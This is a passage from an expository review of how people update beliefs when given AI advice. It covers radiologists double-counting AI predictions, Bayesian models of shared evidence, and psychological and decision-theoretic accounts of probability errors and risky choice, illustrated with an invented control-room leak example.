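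### Separating underweighting from double counting

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' beliefs with a version of Grether's equation, the one that Augenblick and colleagues used for card draws:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

An ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already learned from the X-ray. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own reading. A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses the likelihood ratio the prediction would have for someone who had not seen the X-ray.

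In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the correct likelihood ratio because they chose the urns. Nobody knows it for an X-ray, so the researchers had to estimate it:

1. They used the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients both with and without the AI. The unassisted answer gave the radiologist's own odds.
2. They trained a machine-learning program to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unassisted answers together. Comparing its output with the radiologist's own odds gave the likelihood ratio that an ideal reasoner would use.
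3. They calculated a second likelihood ratio by comparing the AI's prediction only with how common the condition was. This is the one that ignores the overlap.
4. They fitted b and d with each likelihood ratio and checked which version matched the assisted answers better. Because a radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day, they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for that noise.

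The version that ignores the overlap fitted much better, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. It scored 3.25 on the researchers' measure of misfit, compared with about 30 for the versions that account for the overlap.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can push a belief the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI's prediction for one of them is 30%. Compared with patients in general, that is high, and it multiplies the odds by 3.9. But this radiologist has looked at the X-ray and puts the probability at 0.60. For X-rays that look so suspicious, the AI's prediction is usually well above 30%, so 30% is reassuring. If the correct likelihood ratio is 1/3, the radiologist's probability should fall to 0.33. With the estimated weights, it rises:

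odds = 1.5^0.88 × 3.9^0.26 = 2.0, which is a probability of 0.67

Underweighting the AI could not by itself explain the harm from uncertain predictions. Someone who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but stops too soon, so any resulting change in their decision is an improvement. The harm is therefore good evidence of double counting. In 22.5% of the assessments, the two likelihood ratios pointed in opposite directions, as in the example. In those assessments, the AI raised the average error by 0.042, whereas it would have lowered an ideal reasoner's error by 0.085.

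The estimates of b and d assume that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything their reading has in common with the AI's, which is hard to check. Grether's equation may also be wrong for other kinds of advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21. Participants changed their beliefs most when the verdict contradicted a strong belief, whereas in Grether's equation a given piece of evidence moves a belief of 0.5 much further than a belief of 0.05.

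A simpler rule predicted their answers better. Under this rule, a person's belief moves part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the verdict. Someone who starts at 0.05 and moves a third of the way to 0.5 ends at 0.20, while someone at 0.70 already agrees and doesn't change. A display manager would therefore need one updating rule for software that displays "leak likely" and another for software that displays a probability.

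### Human or machine, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues next worked out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They let the choice depend on the prediction, assumed a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, and tried a wide range of costs for missing a condition. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction.

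If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best arrangement would be very different. Even with a miss costing $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases to save time, and radiologists would decide the rest after seeing its prediction. The advice to keep the two apart therefore holds only while radiologists keep making these errors. It also treats one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would work the same way if they knew the AI had already decided the clear cases. The advice depends on how good this AI was, too. CheXpert dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray, which is partly why the radiologists had something to add. The advice doesn't depend on Grether's equation, because the researchers calculated it from the errors they observed.

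A display should hide a prediction when its EVDI is negative, but it is less clear which predictions those are. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) also found that the AI should decide the cases it was confident about, but that people should see its full prediction for the uncertain ones. In radiology, however, the uncertain predictions were the harmful ones. In both experiments, there was little to gain from showing people the AI's prediction. In fact-checking, it added a negligible amount to what automating the confident cases had already achieved.

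### How much overlap is too much

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models when double counting outweighs the value of the new information. A person has to estimate a number, such as the true pressure in a tank, and the loss is the average squared error. The person and the AI each have some small clues from the same large pool, and each reports the average of the clues they have.

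An estimate's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so an estimate with a precision of 4 is typically off by about a half. More clues give higher precision. Let τ0 be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τH the precision of the person's clues, and τA the precision of the AI's clues, and let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Working alone, the person has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τH) and the AI has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τA).

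A person who neglects the overlap weights each source by its precision, as if all the errors were independent. If they were, the loss would be 1/T, where T = τ0 + τH + τA. But the shared clues make the person's error and the AI's error rise and fall together, with a covariance of λ/τH. The weights on the two estimates are τH/T and τA/T, so the extra loss is

2 × (τH/T) × (τA/T) × (λ/τH) = 2λτA/T²

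and the total is

loss = 1/T + 2λτA/T²

The next table uses τ0 = 1, τH = 4 and λ = 0.8, so the person already has four fifths of the AI's clues. The last column gives the values for an ideal reasoner who sees the same two estimates and allows for the overlap.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Ideal reasoner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
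| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

The weak AI makes the person perform worse, because it adds little new information and repeats a lot of evidence that the person then counts twice. At a precision of 4, the pair does better than either one alone, but at 5 the AI does better without the person.

With these numbers, the AI starts to help the person when its precision reaches 3, but from about 4.4 it does better alone, so the pair is the best choice only between those values. If the person had less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI would help. If the person had more than 90% of the AI's clues, the pair would never be the best choice, whatever the AI's precision.

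The shared clues have a precision of λτA, which cannot exceed τH because the person cannot share more clues than they have. In the example, this limits the AI's precision to 5. At that limit, the AI has every clue the person has, and one fifth of its clues are new to the person. An ideal reasoner would then adopt the AI's estimate outright, which is why 0.167 appears twice in the last row. An AI could have a precision of 10 only if the person had at most 40% of its clues.

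The person in this model gives the AI full weight, unlike the radiologists. If the person gave it a quarter of that weight, the loss with the weakest AI in the table would fall from 0.211 to 0.198, slightly better than working alone, and the loss with the strongest would rise from 0.180 to 0.187. Distrusting the AI lowers the loss when the AI is weak and repeats what the person knows, but raises it by more as the AI improves.

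*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of distrust into a related model and fitted it to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave it only about 0.29 of the appropriate weight. In a simulation, correcting the weight added about 2.6 percentage points for people with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing for those with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The data contained too little overlap to show clearly whether people noticed it, so they only weakly test the double-counting part of the model.

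### Learning how reliable a machine is

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people learn from experience how much weight to give an AI's answers. A simulated AI helped 240 people with three tasks of ten questions each. It was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After every question, people saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

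How far people should have moved depends on how firmly they held their first estimate of the AI's accuracy. The researchers inferred that firmness by asking people beforehand what they would think after one correct or one incorrect answer. Suppose someone puts the AI's accuracy at 60%, as firmly as if they had already seen nine of its answers. A mistake on the tenth should lower the estimate by 60/10 = 6 points, to 54%. On average, people moved about half as far as they should have, which would leave this person at 57%.

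They also carried their beliefs from task to task. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because the same system was supposedly doing all three, and skill at one could reasonably count as some evidence of skill at another. The carry-over could still mislead an operator, since software that is excellent at spotting bad sensors may be poor at spotting leaks, and the operator would take a while to find out.

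Experience with a real system changes behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, but the records don't show which. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all, so an action model would need to be fitted to the individual.

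### Could training or a different display remove the errors?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment double-counted despite having had some training. They read how the AI worked and how accurate it was, looked at 50 examples of X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. They also read in the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray. In the photograph experiment, telling people about the AI's accuracy did not change the pattern either. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether longer training or more experience would correct the double-counting.

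Training that corrects only the underweighting could make estimates worse. The radiologist whose probability rose from 0.60 to 0.67, when it should have fallen to 0.33, would reach 0.85 by giving the AI full weight and still ignoring the overlap. A course would also have to teach experts to account for the overlap, which is harder to teach because it differs from case to case.

Teaching people to judge their own accuracy may be a better start. In the fact-checking experiment, people underused the AI more from overrating their own evidence than from underrating the AI's. Consistent with this, Martin found that among the radiologists with similar unassisted accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is only a correlation, and it lost statistical significance when Martin used a more detailed measure of that match.

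A display could avoid double counting by leaving out what the operator already knows. In the model with shared clues, if the AI reports the average of only its new clues, the operator can correctly treat that report as independent. With an AI of precision 4, this lowers the loss from 0.190 to 0.172. Even an ideal reasoner who sees the AI's overall estimate has a higher loss, 0.184, because that estimate mixes old clues with new ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss, for much the same reason, but none of these studies tested such a display.

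Adaptive support would also need a good model of the operator's beliefs. In a control room, software might be able to track which gauges the operator has read, but inferring what a radiologist has noticed in an X-ray is much harder. Alternatively, the person could report a probability and a program could combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that an ideal combination would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists they studied, but warned that people might skew their reports once they knew how the program used them.

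Even the right belief model would leave the underweighting. Return to the operator who has seen the low reading and missed the trend, and suppose that this operator has the radiologists' weights. If the screen displays the software's overall estimate of 0.11, the operator's probability of a leak ends at 0.54. If it displays only the new evidence, that the trend is twelve times as probable with a faulty sensor, the result is

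odds of a leak = 1.5^0.88 × (1/12)^0.26 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43

The new display moves the operator closer to 0.11, but the operator still halts the burn.

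## Why people combine evidence incoherently

The weights that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists measure how far beliefs go wrong, but don't explain why. The cause matters for a display manager because explanations that fit the same errors on the current screen can predict different errors when the operator has less time or the screen lists more faults. The main candidates are mental shortcuts, random errors in memory, small mental samples, imprecise calculation and limited attention, and several may operate at once.

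### Similarity and ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer a hard question about probability by answering an easier one. Using the representativeness heuristic, they might judge how closely a case resembles a typical member of a category. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, so people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Using the availability heuristic, they might judge how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", or had "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher figure for the "ing" words because they are easier to think of, although every such word has "n" as its sixth letter.

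In the invented leak case, suppose that 100 past problems include 20 leaks and 80 sensor faults, but that each leak is four times as likely to come to mind as each fault because leaks are frightening. The operator then recalls leaks and faults equally often and starts with a probability of 0.5 for a leak instead of 0.2. The low reading raises this to 0.86. An operator who ignores the base rate because the reading looks like a leak would also answer 0.86. The two operators would differ only in their estimates before seeing the reading, which would be 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

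Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, collected evidence that similarity cannot fully explain the conjunction fallacy. People also commit it when they bet on one-off future events, when they judge imaginary aliens about whom they have no stereotypes, and even when the two halves of the statement concern different people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist. The heuristics also seldom predict the size of an error, so they are hard to turn into a belief model.

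### Random errors in memory

Costello and Watts proposed instead that people follow the probability rules but misread their memories. To judge how often something happens, a person counts the remembered cases in which it did. They misread each case with a small probability d, taking a "yes" for a "no" or the reverse. If the answer without errors would be p, then

average estimate = (1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = p + d − 2dp

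With d at 0.1, an operator whose error-free answer would be 0.11 gives 0.19 on average, and one whose answer would be 0.60 gives 0.58. Any single "no" is as likely to be misread as any single "yes", but a rare event has many more "no"s to misread, so the estimates move towards one half.

The same arithmetic explains why a list of specific faults can seem more probable than the general category they belong to. Suppose there are four kinds of sensor fault, each with a probability of 0.2. The estimate for each kind averages 0.26, so the four add up to 1.04 on average, while the estimate for "some sensor fault" averages 0.74. Noise can also produce conjunction fallacies even when similarity plays no role, because estimates for "a leak" and "a leak from a cracked valve" vary separately and the second is sometimes higher.

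To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for a sum in which the noise should cancel. For any two events, the probability rules require that

p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B) = 0

Noise adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so people's answers should still give zero on average. If people used mental shortcuts instead, there would be no reason for the errors to cancel. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as cloudy and cold. The sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though 49% of the conjunction judgments were fallacies. In a second experiment with 66 people, those with noisier answers committed the fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

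The cancellation was weaker the second time, when the sum averaged −3.90 and another sum that should also have been zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two to get −0.01, but pooling hides errors in opposite directions. Their basic model also limits conjunction fallacies to 50% of answers, well below the 85% in the Linda experiment. They attributed the difference to flaws in that experiment, and later added extra noise for conjunctions. The 2012 model covers only simple probabilities, such as how common leaks are. Costello and Watts later extended it to conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a leak given a low reading.

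### A few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, obtained the same drift towards one half without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines a few cases, counts them, and then corrects for having so few. Their example is a game at a village fair in which players throw balls at coconuts on sticks. Someone who imagines a single throw, and pictures the coconut falling, should not conclude that every throw will succeed. The correction adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count:

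estimate = (successes + β) / (samples + 2β)

With β at 1, one success out of one gives 2/3 instead of 1. If β roughly suits the world, this adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average, but it also makes them incoherent. If the one imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off, the person gives a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it and leaving it in place. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

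For simple events, the two models predict the same average whenever

d = β / (samples + 2β)

Eight samples with β at 1 correspond to a d of 0.1, so this operator also turns 0.11 into 0.19. Telling the models apart requires other kinds of data, such as estimates of conditional probability, like the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, people can misread both the ice and the frost, so the errors compound. In the sampler, people estimate a conditional probability the same way as any other. In two experiments designed around this difference, the sampler predicted people's average answers better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the number of samples the researchers assumed.

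Time pressure would provide another test. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) explain in *The samplr package* that drawing fewer samples moves the sampler's most extreme estimates towards one half but doesn't move the noise model's. If the operator is rushed and draws two samples instead of eight, the sampler's average estimate rises from 0.19 to 0.31. The noise model's average stays at 0.19, but its estimates scatter more.

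Scatter matters because the operator acts on a single estimate, not the average. With eight samples, the estimate passes the one-third threshold for halting only if at least three show a leak, which happens 5% of the time. With two samples, one leak is enough, which happens 21% of the time. An operator who hurries and draws two samples instead of eight would therefore halt needlessly about four times as often, even though the evidence on the screen is the same and the average belief is still below the threshold.

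Mental samples may also depend on one another. Castillo and colleagues describe sampling methods in which each case is a small step from the last, so a short run stays close to its starting point. An operator who thought of a leak first would then overestimate the probability of a leak, and more so when hurried.

### Knowing the direction but not the size

The noise model and the sampler both make estimates too moderate, so neither can explain why people overreact to weak evidence. If a card correctly identifies one of two equally likely decks 52% of the time, the deck it indicates has a probability of 0.52. Noise with d at 0.1 would lower the average estimate to 0.516. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to people's answers gives 0.53, which is a tiny error but in the opposite direction to the one both models predict.

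Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can easily see which deck a card favours but have trouble working out how strongly. Aware that their guess is rough, they move it towards a typical strength:

perceived strength = (typical strength)^0.24 × (actual strength)^0.76

Strength is again the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The typical strength in their data was 0.58, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so people exaggerate weaker evidence and play down stronger evidence. Someone who does this with the oscillating trend knows that it suggests a bad sensor, but treats its likelihood ratio of 12 as about 6.

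If this explanation is right, the error should grow as people's guesses become vaguer. It was larger among people with less practice and among those with lower scores on a short reasoning test. It also grew when the two decks were not mirror images, which makes the calculation harder. In that case, the exponent on actual strength fell from 0.76 to 0.56, and by that curve people would treat the low pressure reading as a likelihood ratio of 3.2 instead of 3.9.

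Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber developed a related idea called cognitive uncertainty. People who doubt their own calculation mix its result with a default, often fifty-fifty:

reported belief = w × calculated belief + (1 − w) × default

With w at 0.7, a calculated probability of 0.11 becomes 0.23. The two ideas lead to different predictions about weak evidence. Someone who is unsure even which way a reading points will tend towards not reacting, and so will underreact. People can overreact only if they know the direction. A trainee who doesn't understand the trend plot may therefore ignore it, while one who has learned only that swings mean a bad sensor may overreact to a faint wobble.

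Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich, in *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, tested the effect of complexity by giving 1,036 Americans professional inflation forecasts in simpler or more complex forms. People given a more complex form revised their expectations less, but they did not report significantly more uncertainty afterwards. The result is therefore stronger evidence that complexity reduces revision than that uncertainty is the cause.

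### Several signals and several hypotheses

People's answers also depend on how the evidence arrives. Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, used the numbers from the cab problem in a story about business projects, with about 100 people in each group. One group learned that 85% of projects fail, and then saw a signal, correct 80% of the time, that theirs would succeed. Other groups started from fifty-fifty and received the 85% figure as a signal of failure that was correct 85% of the time. The mathematics is the same in every case.

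| How the information arrived | Average probability of success |
|---|---|
| Base rate, then the 80% signal | 64% |
| The 85% signal, then the 80% signal | 61% |
| Both signals at once | 42% |
| The 80% signal, then the 85% signal | 32% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

On average, people no longer neglected the base rate when both signals arrived together. When the signals arrived in sequence, people gave too much weight to the latest one, even though the screen reminded them of the first.

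People who saw signals simultaneously did not always combine them correctly. When two signals conflict, Bayes' rule gives the less accurate one a 41% chance of being right if their accuracies are 85% and 80%, but a 26% chance if they are 97% and 92%, although the gap is five points in both cases. Subtracting the gap from 50% gives 45% each time. People's answers fell between the results of subtraction and Bayes' rule. With accuracies of 95% and 85%, for example, subtraction gives 40%, Bayes' rule gives 23%, and people averaged 33%.

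Shrinking towards one half does not seem to be the explanation here, because people had no trouble giving extreme answers. After one signal with 95% accuracy, nearly 80% of answers were exactly right. That test was easy, since people could copy the figure from the screen, but Agranov and Reshidi also reanalysed Enke and Graeber's data and found that the accuracies still predicted the size of people's errors after accounting for how unsure people said they were.

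In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied the number of hypotheses. In their two-stage model, people first concentrate on the hypothesis that best matches the evidence, which in effect counts the evidence more than once. They then calculate imprecisely and drift towards giving every hypothesis the same probability.

Suppose a red ball comes from one of two bags, in which 70% and 30% of the balls are red. The redder bag should get a probability of 0.70. Someone who counts the ball three times gets

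0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

If this person then gives that result a weight of 0.4 and an equal split a weight of 0.6, the answer is 0.67, which is too low. With three bags containing 40%, 50% and 60% red balls, the reddest bag should get a probability of 0.28, but the same person gives it 0.30, which is too high. The settings are invented, but the reversal matches what Ba and colleagues found. People generally underreacted with two bags, and most overreacted with three. The overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11.

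Imprecision alone explained the two-bag results as well as the full model did. In the more complex problems, it explained only 36% of the predictable variation that Bayes' rule missed, while the full model explained 92%. Overreaction also increased when the researchers limited people's attention. Similarity therefore has a role in this model too, as a guide to where people look first.

The bags differ only in their share of red balls, so they can be ordered on a scale, but engine faults cannot. Ba and colleagues found that people could underreact when the evidence best matched a hypothesis in the middle of the scale. The two-bag result should therefore apply more safely to a choice between a leak and a faulty sensor than the 11-bag result does to Vista's full list of faults.

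### Sound reasoning from other premises

People who seem incoherent may also be reasoning soundly from premises the researcher does not share. An operator may distrust a sensor or have forgotten an earlier reading, as the agents with decaying memories did. A participant may suspect that the experimenter is lying.

Distrust can look exactly like noise. Someone who thinks a figure has an 80% chance of being honest, and is otherwise worthless, should turn 0.90 into

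0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The noise model with d at 0.1 gives the same average. A researcher could distinguish distrust from noisy memory by asking the same question several times. A distrustful person with a settled view would repeat the same answer, while a person with a noisy memory would give different ones.

Another method is to ask people for their own premises and check whether their conclusions follow. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reanalyses the answers of 294 people who judged whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. Cao and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, found that people accurately combined their prior probabilities with the new information. Comparing the answers only with official statistics might have made an error in the premises look like an error in reasoning.

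Putting the earlier evidence back on the screen tests whether forgetting caused an error. If the error disappears, forgetting was the cause. Agranov and Reshidi's reminder did not remove the extra weight on the latest signal, so forgetting is an unlikely cause there. Distrust of the signal does not explain their results either. To reach 61%, a person would have to treat the 85% signal as about 72% accurate. The same distrust would give 61% when both signals arrived together, but people who saw them together averaged 42%.

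Some judgments are incoherent whatever the person believes. If people understand the question as intended, no belief about Linda can make her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Costello and Watts describe experiments that ruled out misunderstanding by using bets, or by adding "a bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option. Conjunction fallacy rates fell to between 10% and 50%. However, Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, found that people's judgments were generally coherent more often than expected by chance, except in the kind of setting known to cause the conjunction fallacy.

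### Predictable and random errors on a display

The explanations have different consequences for a display manager. Most of the entries below on time pressure follow from the models' formulas and still need testing with operators.

| Explanation | Predictable error | With less time | With more items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and recall | Towards whatever fits best or comes to mind first | No definite prediction | Depends on which items stand out |
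| Misread memories | Towards one half | More scatter, same average | Separate faults add up to too much |
| Mental samples | Towards one half | More scatter and a stronger pull | Stronger pull if each fault gets fewer samples |
| Imprecise strength | Weak evidence counts too much and strong evidence too little | Larger error if guesses get vaguer | Larger error if the sum gets harder |
| Limited attention | Towards the best-matching hypothesis | More overreaction if attention suffers | Underreaction can become overreaction |

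For an operator reading gauges, imprecise strength and limited attention seem the better starting point, because they concern how people react to new evidence and can produce both overreaction and underreaction. The sampler is more useful for predicting how an operator judges the base rate of leaks from experience. Unlike a fixed bias, it also explains why the same operator can reach different beliefs from the same screen on different days. A display manager cannot predict which belief the operator will reach, but it can estimate how often that belief will pass the threshold for halting.

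Those estimates may not carry over from one screen to another. Agranov and Reshidi fitted the curve from Augenblick and colleagues to their own data. When people started from fifty-fifty odds and saw a single signal, the exponent was 1.09, close to the Bayesian value of 1. When they learned an informative base rate first, it was 1.78, so they exaggerated the differences between weak and strong signals instead of understating them. A display manager that learned an operator's habits from one layout could therefore correct in the wrong direction on another.

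## The gap between expected utility and actual choice

Even an exact model of an operator's beliefs would not let a display manager predict her actions with certainty. Suppose an operator in the invented leak case puts the probability of a leak at 0.20. With the gold-standard model's utilities, continuing the burn has an expected utility of 80 and halting has 64. The operator might still halt, because her utilities differ from the model's or because she gives a small chance of disaster more weight than its probability warrants. She might also choose differently tomorrow, or follow a drill without comparing the two actions.

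### The rules behind expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected utility follows from four rules, or axioms, about a person's preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
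- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.

Anyone who obeys all four rules chooses as if they assigned each outcome a utility and picked the option with the highest average utility. The rules also give the utilities a meaning. In the leak case, the best outcome scores 100, the worst scores 0, and halting with a broken sensor scores 60, so the operator should find halting with a broken sensor exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

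Independence is the rule that people most famously break. In 1953 Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

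Many people prefer A to B because A is certain, but prefer D to C because a 10% chance feels much the same as an 11% chance. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so the independence axiom implies that they should not affect either choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Choosing A over B means that 11 × u($1 million) is greater than 10 × u($5 million) + u(nothing), and choosing D over C means that it is smaller, so no utilities can satisfy both.

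People who break the rule often approve of it. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) cites an experiment in which 82% of participants wanted their choices to obey a closely related rule, under which replacing a part that two gambles share should not change which gamble a person prefers.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known attempt to describe what people do instead. It makes two changes to expected utility. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more. They also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. With the typical settings that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the formulas are

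value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

weight of p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Suppose the scores in the leak case are amounts of money, and the operator who puts the probability of a leak at 0.20 has a reference point of 60, the result of halting when only the sensor is broken. Continuing then offers her an 80% chance of gaining 40 and a 20% chance of losing 60. Halting offers a 20% chance of gaining 20 and otherwise no change.

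continue = 0.607 × 25.7 − 0.257 × 82.6 = −5.6

halt = 0.261 × 13.96 = 3.6

Prospect theory therefore predicts that she will halt, although continuing has an expected utility 16 points higher. The prediction depends heavily on the reference point. If she regards a complete burn as normal and everything below 100 as a loss, continuing scores −33 and halting −49, so the theory predicts that she will continue. To use the theory, a display manager would need to know the operator's reference point as well as her beliefs.

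The weights also account for choices like Allais's. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky reported that 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. In both choices, the larger prize is four fifths as likely as the smaller one. But the larger prize's weight is 61% of the smaller prize's when the smaller prize is certain and 90% after the division, which is enough to reverse the preference. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect.

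### The same question, a different answer

Both theories, as described so far, predict a single choice for each person and problem, but people sometimes choose differently when they face the same problem again. When Colin Camerer repeated a choice between gambles in a 1989 experiment, 32% of participants reversed their answer. John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people answer 100 such questions on two occasions and found in 1994 that about a quarter of the answers changed. If people have a usual answer to each question and depart from it at random, that rate of change means about 15% of answers are departures, so even a perfect model of someone's usual choices would be wrong that often.

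Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times in a row and told them so. Most participants still varied their answers, so forgetting the earlier answer does not explain all of the variation. Some may have preferred to mix their answers as a way to hedge. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested that explanation against two others, random error and uncertainty about one's own preferences. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing.

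Random errors can also look like a violation of the axioms. Dividing the chances in both options by four divides the difference in their expected utility by four, so errors of the same size reverse the choice more often. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone who takes the certain amount 80% of the time will take its scaled-down version only 58% of the time. This looks like the common ratio effect, even though the person maximises expected utility apart from the errors.

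*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) proposes a stricter test. Errors of this sort can move a choice towards fifty-fifty but not past it, so the test counts the effect only if the majority switches sides, as it did for Kahneman and Tversky. A survey of 143 studies had found evidence of the effect in 78% of them. Under the stricter test, 41% showed the effect and 7% showed the reverse. In a newer set of experiments with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, 10% showed the effect and 10% showed the reverse. The effect seems to be real but concentrated in the kinds of gambles that researchers have usually chosen to study.

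Randomness also matters when researchers measure utilities by asking people to price gambles. People often choose the safer of two gambles but price the riskier one higher. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, showed that noisy answers can produce this discrepancy even when preferences are stable, although psychologists have taken it as a sign that stable preferences do not exist. Allowing for such noise, 80% to 90% of the 747 experiments they examined were consistent with stable preferences. They then made stronger assumptions about the noise to analyse the experiments that had collected both choices and prices from the same people, and rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than prices in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. Utilities measured by survey,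 like those Vista used, may therefore differ from the ones that would best predict an operator's choices, and the direction of the difference is hard to guess.

### Attitudes to risk or difficult sums?

Prospect theory describes what people choose but does not establish why. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, argued that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50, so attitudes to risk could not justify valuing it at any other amount.

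People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the opposite with losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who made more of these errors with the lotteries also tended to make more with the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62.

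Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues replied in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that the design had confused people. Three quarters of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants had given incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and most of the answer scale lies above that, so a random answer will probably be too high, while for a 90% chance it will probably be too low.

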